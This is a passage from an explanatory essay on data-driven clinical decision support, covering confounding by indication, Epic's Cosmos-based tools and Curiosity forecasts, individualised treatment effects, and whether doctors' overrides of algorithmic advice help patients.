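Longhurst, Harrington and Shah (2014), in *A 'green button' for using aggregate patient data at the point of care*, proposed making such searches routine. A clinician without good trial evidence would press a button in the record software and see how similar patients had fared. The questions clinicians asked would also show where evidence was most needed, and hospitals could then run cheap randomised trials on those questions through the same software. Later products have mostly dropped this second part of the proposal.

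*Using aggregate patient data at the bedside via an on-demand consultation service* (Callahan, Gombar and colleagues, 2021) describes a service that Stanford tried between 2017 and 2019, in which a team of specialists used other patients' records to answer clinicians' questions. A clinician emailed a question, and a doctor trained in informatics helped to specify the patients, the treatment, the alternative, the outcome and the time period. A data specialist then searched the records, and a data scientist ran the comparison. The clinician received a written report and a meeting to go through it. To help with one child's case, the team found 118 young patients with mononeuritis multiplex, a rare disorder that damages several separate nerves. Those patients' other diagnoses, together with further tests, suggested that the child had an illness following a virus, and the child improved on steroids.

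The team completed 83 of the first 100 requests, with a median turnaround of five days and an estimated cost of $550 each. Ten led the clinician to change patient care, and 52 guided further research. The effect on care was modest, and the clinicians, who had volunteered to use the service, may have been more inclined than most to find it useful. The conversation at the start probably mattered as much as the statistics, because someone had to decide what "similar" meant for that patient. The researchers later founded a company, Atropos Health, to offer the service nationally, according to Shah Lab's *Informatics Consultation Service at Stanford*.

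Epic's version is closer to an actual button. *'Best Care' Will Use Real-World Data from Cosmos for Clinical Decision Support* (2022) announced a pilot that would start with high blood pressure. The product, Best Care Choices for My Patient, is now live at nearly 60 organisations. It takes details from the open record, finds similar patients in Cosmos, and shows which treatments they received and how they responded. A related feature, Look-Alikes, connects a doctor who has a puzzling case with others who have treated a similar one. Look-Alikes avoids most of the statistical problems because a colleague can explain why they chose a treatment.

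### Why the better drug can look worse

Doctors choose treatments partly by how ill their patients are, which distorts comparisons between treatments. Researchers call this distortion confounding by indication. For example, doctors might tend to give drug A to severe cases and drug B to mild ones.

| Patients | Deaths on drug A | Deaths on drug B |
|---|---|---|
| Severe | 80 of 400 (20%) | 25 of 100 (25%) |
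| Mild | 4 of 100 (4%) | 20 of 400 (5%) |
| All | 84 of 500 (16.8%) | 45 of 500 (9.0%) |

Drug A has a lower death rate than drug B among both severe and mild cases, but nearly twice the death rate overall. The overall rates are correct, but they differ mostly because 80% of the patients on drug A were severely ill, compared with 20% of those on drug B. A screen that showed only the overall rates would steer doctors towards the worse drug.

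If the record includes severity, an analyst can correct the comparison in several ways. The simplest is to calculate the death rate for each drug in each severity group, then average the two groups in the same proportions for both drugs. Half of the 1,000 patients are severe, so drug A's adjusted rate is 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 4% = 12%, and drug B's is 0.5 × 25% + 0.5 × 5% = 15%. Matching gives the same answer. The analyst pairs each of the 100 severe patients on drug B with a severe patient on drug A, does the same for the mild patients, and finds 24 deaths among 200 patients on drug A and 30 among 200 on drug B. Matching leaves the other 600 patients out of the comparison.

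Real patients differ in hundreds of ways, and few pairs match on all of them. Analysts therefore often use a propensity score, the probability that a patient with a given record would receive drug A. In the example above, the score is 0.8 for severe patients and 0.2 for mild ones. Comparing patients with equal scores balances, on average, the recorded characteristics used to calculate the score. The Stanford service reported its results both with this method and with simple matching on age, sex, length of record and year. In the example, simple matching would barely adjust for severity unless older patients were also sicker.

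None of these methods can adjust for something nobody recorded, and partial recording may not be enough. Suppose doctors had coded severity for only 80% of the severe patients on each drug. The other 20% would be counted as mild, and more of them are on drug A. The same adjustment would then give 14.7% deaths for drug A and 13.6% for drug B, so drug B would still wrongly look safer. A database ten times the size would give the same wrong result with a narrower margin of error. The problem is worst where clinicians judge well, because if they choose the stronger drug after noticing a patient's grey colour or laboured breathing but never code what they saw, the comparison lacks the information that guided their choice.

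Researchers can estimate how much bias remains by asking questions whose answers they already know. Callahan and colleagues ran their method on pairs of drugs and outcomes that earlier researchers had classed as unrelated. It reported a link for 27 of 137 pairs in one set and 7 of 42 in another, false positive rates of 20% and 17%. At the usual threshold for statistical significance, chance alone should produce about 5%, so most of these errors probably came from confounding or other bias. The team also repeated consultations in insurance databases, and 68% to 74% of the results agreed, which they note is about how often randomised trials agree with one another. But two American databases can produce the same wrong result because doctors everywhere give the stronger drug to sicker patients.

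Saurabh Gombar, who helped run the Stanford service, criticised automatic versions of it in an essay for STAT (2024). He imagines a man whose blood pressure stays high on a low dose of losartan. The software displays results from 10,000 similar patients, a diuretic looks best, and the doctor adds it. A year later the man has gout, which such diuretics make more likely. Gombar objects that the software defined "similar" without the doctor's input, mixed patients at different stages of treatment, and gave no margin of error. These objections are sound, but the example is weaker than it looks. Guidelines also recommend adding that type of diuretic, so a doctor who relied on trials might have done the same. Gombar is the chief medical officer of Atropos Health, which competes with the products he criticises.

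His questions apply to Best Care Choices. Epic's chief executive, Judy Faulkner, describes its lookalikes as medically and demographically similar, according to TechTarget's *Epic unveils AI-driven Ergo Visit at 2026 UGM* (2026). Early users have sometimes found that the most common drug was not the best one for a certain type of patient. That could be a real discovery, but confounding by indication would produce the same result if doctors kept the less common drug for healthier patients. To tell the two apart, an outsider would need to know how the tool adjusts for severity and whether its results match those of trials that addressed the same questions. Even a sound comparison gives an average over the lookalikes, whose individual responses may differ.

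### Simulated futures

Epic's Curiosity models work more like a language model. *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (Waxler, Blazek and colleagues, 2025) describes them under their earlier name, Comet. The team, mostly Epic employees with others from Microsoft and Yale, turned each patient's record into a chronological sequence of codes, using a vocabulary of 7,105 codes. A laboratory result becomes one code for the test and another for which tenth of all results it falls in. A prescription becomes codes for the drug but not its dose, and separate codes mark the passing of time. The team trained the models to predict each event from those before it, using 115 billion events from 118 million adults.

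To make a forecast, the software gives the model a patient's history. The model draws the next event at random according to its estimated probability, adds it to the sequence and continues, perhaps for two simulated years. The software repeats this dozens of times, producing a set of timelines that differ because the draws are random. If a stroke appears in 6 of 60 timelines, the forecast risk is 10%. The software can use the same timelines to forecast many other outcomes, such as how often the patient will visit an emergency department, without a separate model for each.

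The team compared Curiosity with single-purpose models on 78 tasks. For predicting readmission within 30 days of leaving hospital, its AUC was 0.770, compared with 0.717 for the best alternative. It also did better on most tests involving flare-ups of chronic disease, but worse at predicting diagnoses such as heart attack and stroke in patients treated for high cholesterol, which the team could not explain. According to the paper's summary, the largest model matched or outperformed the specialised models on most tasks. On its website, Epic omits "matched" and says that Curiosity outperformed them in a majority of cases.

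These tests used a random tenth of the patients in the same dataset. They show that the model works on new patients from the same hospitals and years, but not that it would work elsewhere or after medical practice changes. The team did not check accuracy within subgroups. The model also had no access to clinical notes, scans or vital signs, so it would miss dizziness that a doctor would notice when a patient stands up.

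A model's forecast can be hard to separate from a doctor's suspicion. Among patients later diagnosed with certain liver, pancreatic or rheumatic diseases, Curiosity often flagged the disease weeks before the diagnosis. But a doctor who suspects pancreatic cancer orders particular tests first, and those orders are in the record. Waxler and colleagues acknowledge that they could not tell whether the model's flags preceded the doctors' suspicions or resulted from them. The first sepsis model had the same problem with antibiotic orders.

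Three Stanford researchers argue in Stanford HAI's *Why 'Zero-Shot' Clinical Predictions Are Risky* (2026) that such models are simulators, and that a count of simulated timelines is not a real probability until someone has checked it against outcomes. They want developers to show that, among patients given a 30% risk, about 30% have the outcome. They also want separate results for rare events, a request that simple arithmetic supports. With 60 timelines, the smallest nonzero risk the software can report is 1 in 60, or 1.7%, yet each of the new diseases in one set of Epic's tests affected fewer than 1.5% of patients. Generating more timelines helps but takes more computing.

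Later work addresses part of the criticism. *Post-ED Trajectory Prediction in Abdominal Pain with a Generative Medical Event Model* (2026), from researchers at Yale, examined 3,000 adults whom emergency departments had sent home with abdominal pain. Curiosity predicted who would return within 30 days and need admission with an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.70 for a conventional model. Its simulated probabilities were typically within about 1.3 percentage points of the observed ones. The patients were not in the training set, but their records came from Cosmos and dated from 2022, a year the training data covered. Twenty organisations are now validating the model, and Epic plans to build it into its record software in March 2027.

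Curiosity forecasts what will probably happen if doctors carry on as they usually do, but it does not yet estimate what would happen if they did something else. Waxler and colleagues leave questions such as "What if metformin were initiated today?" to future work, because answering them would require overcoming confounding by indication. Until then, a doctor who chooses a particular drug because the forecast risk is high is going beyond what the developers tested.

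### When predictions change the records

Once doctors act on a forecast, they change the outcomes that later records will contain. In an example from Char and colleagues, doctors withdraw care from extremely premature infants because software predicts death. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) proved in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* that routine monitoring may miss such a mistake, because a model that harms patients can still be good at separating high-risk from low-risk patients after hospitals start using it.

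Radiotherapy for advanced cancer illustrates their argument, here with invented numbers. At first every patient receives it, and after six months 70 of 100 patients with slow-growing tumours are alive, compared with 40 of 100 with fast-growing ones. A model trained on these results predicts worse survival for patients with fast-growing tumours. The hospital then stops giving them radiotherapy, to spare patients with a poor outlook the side effects. But fast-growing tumours respond best to radiotherapy, and now only 20 of 100 patients with them survive six months. Despite the 20 extra deaths, the model's AUC rises from 0.65 to 0.75. AUC measures how well the model separates patients who survive from those who die, and this is easier now that the two groups' survival rates differ more.

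Comparing predicted with actual survival would reveal a change here, since the model forecast 40% survival and only 20% of patients survived. But the hospital might conclude that the forecast had been too high and lower it to 20%, which would make withholding treatment look even more reasonable. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also showed that if a model's percentages are equally accurate before and after its introduction, using it has not changed outcomes, so a hospital that wants a model to save lives should expect its forecasts to become less accurate.

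A successful tool can make the records used to retrain it misleading. If a sepsis alert leads to early treatment and the patient stays well, the record shows warning signs followed by no sepsis. A model retrained on such records underestimates the danger of those signs. Vaid and colleagues (2023) simulated this effect with data from intensive care patients at two American hospitals. After one round of retraining, with sensitivity held at 90%, a model that predicted death lost between 9% and 39% of its specificity, the share of survivors it correctly left unflagged.

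Epic presents the continual updating of Cosmos as a strength because the data keep up with medical practice. From March 2027, that practice will include decisions made with Curiosity's forecasts on the screen. Building a tool into the record software of a whole network leaves far fewer hospitals for comparison than the thousands that remain when only one hospital uses it. Developers could reduce this problem by storing the advice each clinician saw. They could also withhold the forecast for a small random share of patients, where this is safe, which would preserve some records that the tool had not influenced.

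## When does evidence about groups mislead about one patient?

Trials and comparisons of hospital records both produce averages. The usual one is the average treatment effect, the mean difference in outcome between the treated and untreated groups in a study. A doctor who applies it to one patient is making a prediction that the study did not test. In the 1960s Austin Bradford Hill, the British statistician who pioneered the randomised trial in medicine, said that trials can show which treatment is better on average but "do not answer the practicing doctor's question" of what a drug will probably do for a particular patient. David Kent, a physician at Tufts Medical Center, quotes him in the National Academy of Medicine's *Caring for the Individual Patient* (2019).

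### A drug that helps on average and harms most patients

In a hypothetical trial population of 1,000 people, 800 have a 5% risk of a stroke over the next few years and 200 have a 30% risk, so the mean risk is 10%. A drug cuts everyone's stroke risk by a fifth but causes serious harm, such as a major bleed, in 1.5% of those who take it. For now, this example counts one such harm as equal to one stroke.

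| Patients | Strokes without the drug | Strokes prevented | Serious harms | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 at low risk | 40 | 8 | 12 | −4 (−0.5 points) |
| 200 at high risk | 60 | 12 | 3 | +9 (+4.5 points) |
| All 1,000 | 100 | 20 | 15 | +5 (+0.5 points) |

A guideline panel that saw only the bottom row would recommend the drug to everyone, although four patients in five would do better without it. The average is correct, but nobody in the trial has the average risk. If doctors gave the drug only to the high-risk patients, the net gain would be nine, compared with five if everyone took it.

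Each patient's net benefit is risk × relative reduction − harm. With a relative reduction of 0.2 and a harm of 1.5%, the drug breaks even at a stroke risk of 7.5%. Glasziou and Irwig (1995) recommended this kind of reasoning in *An evidence based approach to individualising treatment*. They argued that doctors should estimate benefit and harm separately instead of asking whether a patient would have qualified for the trial, because benefit usually rises with risk while harm stays fairly constant.

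The gap between the two groups is realistic. Kent, Rothwell and colleagues (2010), in *Assessing and reporting heterogeneity in treatment effects in clinical trials*, report that in large trials the quarter of patients at highest predicted risk often have 5 to 20 times as many bad outcomes as the quarter at lowest risk. Kent gives the example of a group of heart attack patients whose average risk of death was 6%. Half of them had a risk of 3% or less, but a few very sick patients raised the average. The average risk was 1% in the lowest quarter and 16% in the highest.

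### Why nobody observes an individual effect

Splitting the patients by risk gives a more relevant estimate, but 4.5 points is still an average over 200 people. Without the drug, 60 of them would have a stroke, and with it 48 would. The drug therefore prevents a stroke in at least 12 people, but nobody can identify them, because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the drug.

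Even the number who benefit is uncertain. Of every 100 high-risk patients, 30 would have a stroke without the drug and 24 with it. The trial would give this result whether the drug prevented six strokes and caused none or prevented 15 and caused nine. The figures allow for anything from six prevented and none caused to 30 prevented and 24 caused. Some treatments do prevent some strokes and cause others, as Kent, van Klaveren and colleagues (2020) note of surgery to clear a narrowed neck artery in *The predictive approaches to treatment effect heterogeneity (PATH) statement: explanation and elaboration*. They call treatment effects "individualized" rather than "individual" because even the best estimate describes a group of people who share certain characteristics.

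One exception is the n-of-1 trial, in which a single patient alternates several times between a drug and a placebo, ideally without knowing which is which. It suits stable conditions and drugs whose effects appear and wear off quickly. The 74-year-old woman with high blood pressure began a rough version when she stopped a tablet that seemed to make her dizzy. If she restarted it, she could find out whether the dizziness came back, but not whether the tablet would prevent a stroke.

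### Tailoring the average

Researchers usually look for differences between patients by comparing subgroups, such as men and women or old and young. Most trials are too small for this, and making many comparisons will turn up some differences by chance. The investigators in ISIS-2, a 1988 trial of aspirin after a heart attack, showed this by dividing patients by star sign. Aspirin appeared not to help those born under Gemini or Libra. Dividing patients by one characteristic at a time also separates them poorly, since the old and the young both include people at high and low risk.

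Kent and Rodney Hayward argued in JAMA in 2007 that trials should report their results by patients' overall risk. Kent, Paulus and colleagues developed this into guidance with a panel of 16 experts in *The predictive approaches to treatment effect heterogeneity (PATH) statement* (2020). They favour risk modelling, in which an analyst combines many characteristics into one predicted risk for each patient, preferably with a formula developed on data from other people. The analyst then groups the trial's participants by that risk and compares treated with untreated patients in each group. Because the formula uses only facts from before treatment, assignment to the drug is still random within each group, which avoids confounding by indication.

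DANAMI-2, a Danish trial with 1,572 heart attack patients, compared opening the blocked artery with giving drugs to dissolve the clot. The investigators checked subgroups one characteristic at a time and found a consistent benefit from opening the artery. But when researchers later sorted the patients by risk, the high-risk minority had benefited greatly from the procedure, while the low-risk majority had done slightly worse with it than with the drugs.

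Effect modelling, the panel's second method, looks for characteristics that change how well a treatment works. It could reveal more, but it also picks up chance patterns, so the panel recommended it only where there was strong evidence that a characteristic mattered. Later results justify this caution. In *Predictive Modeling of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in RCTs*, Selby, Maas and colleagues (2025) reviewed 65 reports that cited the PATH statement and used one of the two methods to reanalyse trials. They judged 87% of the differences claimed from risk models credible, but only 32% of those from effect models. Two teams applied the same machine-learning method to data from the same two blood pressure trials, and only one team found that the benefit varied.

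In 24 of the 65 reports, Selby and colleagues found a credible difference large enough to change treatment for some patients. For example, the blood thinner apixaban roughly halved the risk of clots in people with cancer, but the two-thirds at lowest risk had no benefit and more bleeding. The researchers who wrote those 24 reports had chosen to look for such differences, so the figure is not an estimate of the share of all trials with misleading averages. Kent also co-wrote the review, so it is not a fully independent test of his method.

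The sickest patients do not always gain the most, either. In hospital patients with COVID-19, a high dose of the blood thinner heparin had no overall benefit, but it seemed to help the 60% at lower risk and harm the 30% at highest risk. The worked example assumed that the drug cut everyone's risk by a fifth. A doctor who assumes this without checking can make the wrong decision.

Averages do fit some patients badly, but that is a poor argument for relying on instinct. Researchers found those patients by analysing more data about each participant, often from several trials together. Kent and Rothwell's team reached the same conclusion in 2010, writing that expert opinion should not replace scientific evidence about how well a treatment works. Most trial reports still compare subgroups one characteristic at a time. A retrieval-based tool that finds such a report will pass on the average, because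 the report contains no tailored estimate.

### Which group does a patient belong to?

Every tailored estimate depends on the choice of a reference class, the group whose results are used to predict the patient's. In 1876 the English mathematician John Venn described why this choice is difficult. Any person has countless characteristics and so belongs to countless groups, each with its own rate of stroke. Kent points out that ten yes-or-no characteristics define more than 1,000 groups, and 20 define more than a million. A trial of 1,000 people would have, on average, about one person per group with ten characteristics, and almost all the groups would be empty with 20.

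The choice of group can reverse the advice. Suppose that 80 of the 800 low-risk patients in the worked example have an irregular heartbeat that the risk formula ignores. Their true stroke risk is 23% and the other 720 patients' risk is 3%, so the average for all 800 is still 5%. The drug would give those 80 patients a net gain of 3.1 points, but a doctor who relied on the formula would withhold it. Both 5% and 23% are accurate for the groups they describe. For this reason, Kent and Paulus's panel accepts that a patient has no single, uniquely identifiable risk.

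A large database such as Epic's Cosmos makes it easier to find similar patients, but it doesn't identify which similarities matter, and it brings back confounding by indication. The panel's research priorities include determining when such data are reliable enough for tailored estimates.

Clinicians face the same problem. A doctor who thinks "patients like her do badly on this" has also picked a reference class, without defining it or counting its members. The problem therefore limits every kind of prediction and doesn't especially favour judgement. The doctor still has the important job of noticing when the tool has left out a characteristic that probably matters, such as the irregular heartbeat.

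### Patients whom trials leave out

Alvan Feinstein, who had urged doctors in 1967 to make their judgement more exact, wrote *Problems in the 'evidence' of 'evidence-based medicine'* with Ralph Horwitz (Feinstein and Horwitz, 1997). They called the aim of basing decisions on evidence laudable, but criticised the collection of trials and pooled analyses treated as the best evidence because it left out many treatments and types of patient. It also gave results for an "average" participant without regard to severity, other illnesses or further details a clinician would consider, and contained little about causes, diagnosis, prognosis or how to comfort patients.

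They also objected to intention-to-treat analysis, which counts patients in the group they were randomly assigned to, even if they later stop or switch treatment. This keeps the comparison fair but can understate what a drug does for someone who takes it. Suppose a quarter of the patients assigned to a drug never take it, and the whole group has 20% fewer strokes than the control group. If those who took the drug were otherwise like those who didn't, it reduced their strokes by about 27%. But people who skip their tablets often differ in other ways, so this correction rests on an assumption that nobody can verify. Kent and van Klaveren's team concedes that intention-to-treat analysis may be less suitable for a decision shared with one patient, and leaves the problem to further research.

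Some of these objections have weakened since 1997. Risk modelling accounts for severity and other illnesses if they were recorded before treatment, and large sets of health records now provide much information on prognosis. The gap in coverage remains, because reanalysing a trial cannot show how the patients it excluded would have fared.

People with several illnesses are the largest group affected. In 2005 Cynthia Boyd and colleagues applied American guidelines to an imaginary 79-year-old woman with five common conditions, including diabetes, osteoporosis and chronic lung disease. If her doctor had followed them all, she would have taken 12 medicines. Twelve medicines make 66 possible pairs, and few trials test even one of these pairs in people like her. Other illnesses also change how much a patient can gain from a treatment. If heart failure is likely to kill a patient within a year, a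 drug that prevents strokes over five years has little time to help, but it can cause a bleed in the first month. A risk model can include the heart failure, but it can't supply results for a combination of treatments that nobody has studied. The objection to relying on group evidence therefore still applies to these patients, although a doctor will usually have little experience of that exact combination either.

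For very rare conditions, there may be no group to draw evidence from. Alexander and Carlisle, in *Ethical Analysis of Normative Biases In Data-Driven Medicine*, describe a couple whose unborn child had a complex heart defect and a genetic deletion known from only a handful of case reports. The parents wanted to discuss possible outcomes before the birth, but the doctors kept saying that only time would tell. A second hospital had no better data, but its team gave rough estimates based on experience with similarly complex cases. The couple moved there, and surgeons repaired the baby's heart on the eighth day. The parents had to make a decision, and an honest guess with its uncertainty stated was more useful to them than no estimate, although one good outcome doesn't show that the estimates were accurate.

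Doctors can overuse the argument that their patient is different. Rothwell (2005) took seriously the question of whom a trial's results apply to, but noted in *External validity of randomised controlled trials* that doctors widely underused treatments that had worked in trials. A patient who differs from the participants may still respond as they did, so the doctor needs a reason to think that the difference changes the benefit or the harm.

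### Is experience a different kind of knowledge?

Mark Tonelli, a lung and intensive care specialist at the University of Washington, argues that even perfect trials would not be enough to decide one patient's care, because research can show what happens on average but never directly whether a treatment will work in "the patient-at-hand". He concludes that clinicians should draw on five sources: research, experience, reasoning from how the body works, the patient's goals and values, and the features of the health system. He says the first three differ in kind, so none always outranks the others. Tonelli made this argument in papers of 1998 and 2006, and restated it in *Integrating clinical research into clinical decision making* (2011).

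Tonelli is right that a trial result does not by itself settle a decision about one patient. But neither does experience or physiology, since both also consist of knowledge gained from other people. He acknowledges that experience is prone to bias and that physiological measures may not match outcomes that matter to patients. Different kinds of evidence can also differ in how reliable they are for a given question. In the 1980s, doctors reasoned that drugs that suppressed extra heartbeats would prevent sudden death after a heart attack. In CAST, the trial that tested this, 63 of 755 patients given either of two such drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 given a placebo. The drugs had suppressed the extra beats, so a doctor watching the heart tracing would have thought the treatment was working.

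A doctor's experience is also a small sample. Suppose a doctor treats 200 of the high-risk patients from the worked example, gives the drug to half of them at random, and remembers every result. There is still almost one chance in five that the treated patients will have at least as many strokes as the others, which would make a useful drug look worthless. Real experience is worse evidence, because doctors don't choose whom to treat at random, lose touch with many patients and remember the dramatic cases best. Confounding by indication affects memories as well as databases, and memories can't be adjusted afterwards for how ill each patient was.

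A narrower version of Tonelli's argument still holds, and it is important. Someone has to decide whether a patient resembles the people in a study closely enough for its results to apply, and the study alone cannot settle that. The doctor also has information about this patient that no trial contains, such as how her blood pressure and balance changed after the last prescription. Such observations deserve the most weight when a treatment's effect is quick and visible, but are of little use for judging whether it protects against a rare event years away.

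### The definition and the practice

Supporters of evidence-based medicine answer most of these critics by pointing out that the 1996 definition by Sackett and colleagues already includes clinical expertise and the patient's preferences. This rebuts the charge that the movement's founders wanted doctors to follow averages blindly. But Sehon and Stanley (2003), in *A philosophical analysis of the evidence-based medicine debate*, object that supporters have defined the term so broadly that it is almost vacuous. If good judgement is part of the definition, every bad decision made with a guideline counts as a failure to practise evidence-based medicine properly, and no result could count against the movement.

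Greenhalgh, Howick and Maskrey (2014), in *Evidence based medicine: a movement in crisis?*, criticised what the movement had become in practice. They argued that commercial interests had misused its name, that there were too many guidelines to manage, and that many statistically significant benefits were marginal for patients. They also thought inflexible rules and computer prompts were producing care organised around management instead of the patient. The worked example illustrates the point about marginal benefits, because the treatment cuts every patient's risk of stroke by 20%, but doctors must treat 100 low-risk patients to prevent one stroke, compared with about 17 high-risk patients.

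Greenhalgh and colleagues wanted to reform the evidence-based medicine movement, and asked it to start from the question "what is the best course of action for this patient, in these circumstances". That question is consistent with Sackett's view, so the dispute is about how institutions use evidence. Hospital software works on coded data, so a hospital can install the part of evidence-based medicine that can be computed and leave the rest to a clinician who has ten minutes. The standard reply defends a definition that the software only partly implements, so it does not answer this objection.

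Chin-Yee and Upshur (2018) extended the debate to big data. They contrasted mathematical approaches to clinical judgement with those that rely on the patient's story and the clinician's character, and argued that medicine would continue to need both. In a separate essay, they argued that data reflect the theories of the people who decided what to measure, that algorithms have inherent limits and can be hard to interpret, and that numbers cannot fully capture human experience.

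The score that used cost as a stand-in for illness illustrates the first problem, but researchers found that fault by analysing data and greatly reduced it by choosing a better target. Testing can partly address the second, since a hospital can measure how reliable a tool is without understanding how it works. The third has changed since 2018, because an LLM can now take a history in the patient's own words, so machines are no longer limited to codes and numbers. Still, neither a doctor nor a machine can use what a patient has not been willing or able to express.

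### Whose weights?

The worked example also assumes that a serious bleed is exactly as bad as a stroke, which no trial can establish. Tonelli calls this the values gap, and his critics agree with him on this point. Gordon Guyatt, who named evidence-based medicine, states in Post, Connor and colleagues' *Clinically meaningful evidence in the age of AI* (2026) that "evidence alone is never sufficient to make a clinical decision". The article promotes UpToDate, but Guyatt's position long predates it.

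The choice of weights changes who should take the drug. A patient who watched her mother live for years with the effects of a stroke might consider a bleed only half as bad as a stroke. For her, the drug breaks even at a stroke risk of 3.75%, so at 5% she would gain slightly from it. Another patient might consider a bleed twice as bad as a stroke. His break-even point is 15%, so at a risk of 10% he should decline the drug, although the first patient should take it at that risk. The advice for high-risk patients would change only if they considered a bleed more than four times as bad as a stroke, so their doctors can recommend the drug with more confidence.

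Any software that only recommends treatment has such weights built in, whether or not its designers discussed them. If it displayed the two estimates separately, a six-point lower risk of stroke and a 1.5% risk of serious harm, the patient could apply her own weights. Researchers have also tried to measure patients' preferences with standard questionnaires and include them in the calculation, but Tonelli doubts that this will work. Someone who has never thought about life after a stroke may have no settled preference to record, and may need to talk with her doctor before she can form one.

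## Do doctors do better when they depart from the rule?

Clinicians can correct a tool's advice when they notice that it has left out something important, such as the fact that a patient has stopped taking a tablet. They can also be wrong about what it has left out. Psychologists were studying whether such corrections help on balance decades before hospitals had much decision support.

### Formulas against experts

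In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, a short book about two ways of making a forecast from facts about a person. An expert can think the facts over, perhaps with colleagues, or a fixed rule such as an equation can combine them, so that everyone who applies it to the same facts gets the same answer. Meehl found about 20 studies that had compared the two. According to Grove and Meehl's *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (1996), the rule did at least as well as the experts in every study.

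Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl returned to the question in the journal Science in 1989, when there were nearly 100 comparisons, and reached much the same conclusion. In one of their examples, 29 judges looked at personality test results from 861 psychiatric patients and tried to tell psychosis from neurosis. A rule that added three of the test's scores and subtracted two others was right 70% of the time, compared with 62% for the average judge and 67% for the best. Dawes and his co-authors thought inconsistency was part of the reason. A formula always gives the same answer for the same facts, but an expert's answer may vary because they are tired or still thinking about the last patient.

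In *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), Grove, Zald and colleagues pooled the studies on human health and behaviour and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate than clinicians on average. Grove and Meehl had earlier counted 136 studies, of which 64 clearly favoured the formula, 64 showed roughly equal accuracy and 8 clearly favoured the clinicians. Grove and Meehl attributed the eight exceptions to chance and to the extra information that some of the clinicians had.

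In almost half of these studies the experts did about as well as the formula, and many of the studies had nothing to do with illness. They also tell us more about who combines a given set of facts more accurately than about who collects better facts. But doctors who depart from a guideline usually say they know something it doesn't take into account.

### The broken leg

Meehl accepted that a person sometimes knows a decisive fact that the formula lacks. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight. Someone who knows that the professor broke his leg this morning should ignore the formula. The accident is too rare for the formula to include, but it certainly happened, and its effect on the evening is obvious.

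Few clinical hunches are this strong. The case of the woman for whom software recommended a third blood pressure drug comes close, because the recommendation was based on her taking two and she had stopped one. A doctor who feels that a patient "doesn't look like a heart attack" has much weaker evidence. The impression may be mistaken, and the doctor probably doesn't know how often patients who give that impression turn out to be well.

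Dawes, Faust and Meehl concluded that clinicians see too many exceptions to rules. They described a study in which a rule identified progressive brain disease correctly in 83% of new cases, while experienced clinicians with the same data were right in 58%. When researchers also showed the clinicians the rule's answer, the clinicians were right in 75%. They lost about a third of the possible gain by departing from the rule.

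Suppose one patient in 100 has a decisive fact that the formula leaves out. A doctor who always spots it, but also mistakenly sees such a fact in 5% of the other patients, will find about six exceptions per 100 patients, of which one is real. Almost every patient has something unusual about them, so a doctor looking for a reason to disagree can usually find one. She may also never learn what would have happened if she had followed the formula's advice.

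Grove and colleagues found that clinicians did worse relative to formulas when the data included a clinical interview, even though talking to patients ought to be a good way to find real exceptions. Clinicians may give too much weight to vivid details from interviews, but the pooled studies can't establish the cause.

### When an override helps

An override is a clinician's decision to go against a recommendation or dismiss an alert. To judge whether overrides help, one has to look at the cases where the clinician and the tool disagree, since the tool makes no difference to the decision in the others. If both kinds of error are equally harmful, overrides help when the clinician is right in more than half of these cases. Otherwise they help when

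p × a > (1 − p) × b,

where p is the share of disagreements in which the clinician is right, a is the harm from following the tool when it is wrong, and b is the harm from overriding it when it is right. Rearranging gives p > b / (a + b).

Suppose a tool recommends testing 100 patients for a heart attack and the doctor would send them all home. Ninety are fine and ten are having a heart attack, so the doctor is right nine times out of ten. But if missing a heart attack is as bad as 20 unnecessary tests, the ten missed heart attacks do as much harm as 200 unnecessary tests, and sending everyone home avoids only 90. The doctor would have to be right more than 20 times in 21, or about 95% of the time, for overriding the tool to help. From experience, she might think she was doing well, since most of the patients she sent home would be fine.

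Now suppose she overrides the tool only for the 30 patients she knows something specific about, such as a clear scan of the heart's arteries last month at another hospital. If 29 of them are fine, she avoids 29 units of harm and causes 20, so patients are better off overall. A doctor who is less accurate than the tool can still improve on it with a few well-chosen overrides. The comparisons that Meehl started mostly involve experts who decide every case, so they are weaker evidence against occasional overrides.

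This test is hard to apply to real patients because when a doctor sends a patient home without a medical test, there is no result to show whether the decision was right. Two groups of economists have tried to get around this problem.

### Who gets tested for a heart attack

Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, studied 246,265 emergency visits to a large American hospital between 2010 and 2015. They trained software on two-thirds of the data to predict what a test for a blocked heart artery would find, using only facts available when the doctor decided whether to test. They used the predictions to pick out groups of patients in the remaining third whose care looked questionable, then checked what had happened to those patients rather than assuming the predictions were right.

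Doctors tested many people who were very unlikely to benefit. On average the tests cost $89,714 per year of life saved, which American health economists would usually consider acceptable. But 62% of the tests cost more than $150,000 per year of life saved.

Doctors also left many apparently high-risk patients untested. They might have had good reasons, since they could observe things about the patient that were missing from the software's data. Mullainathan and Obermeyer found some evidence that they did. When they added electrocardiograms (tracings of the heart's electrical activity) for the patients who had them, the predicted risk fell for 97.5% of patients and for all of the untested patients at highest risk. Anyone who relied only on the first predictions would have overestimated the doctors' mistakes.

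Outcomes among the untested patients suggest that many of the mistakes were real. Within 30 days, those at high predicted risk had serious heart problems at rates well above the level at which existing guidelines recommend testing, and a third of these events were fatal. Many of these patients did not even have an electrocardiogram, which is cheap and harmless. Doctors who recognised the danger but thought a patient too frail for invasive treatment would still have had reason to order one.

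The best evidence comes from comparing shifts, because some groups of staff order more tests than others and patients don't choose which group is on duty. Overall, patients who arrived during shifts that tested more did not have clearly better health afterwards. But high-risk patients who arrived during the highest-testing shifts had a death rate 2.5 percentage points lower over the following year, a relative reduction of 32%.

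Doctors seemed to use too simple a picture of risk and to give too much weight to typical symptoms such as chest pain. It is much less clear how many patients they should have tested but didn't, with estimates ranging from 15.6% to 99.5% of the number they did test, depending on the assumptions. The doctors had not seen the software's predictions, so the study measures their unaided judgement and can't show which predictions they would have overridden. Still, a general instruction to order fewer tests looks risky, because staff who tested less also missed more of the patients who needed testing.

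### A stroke guideline, analysed twice

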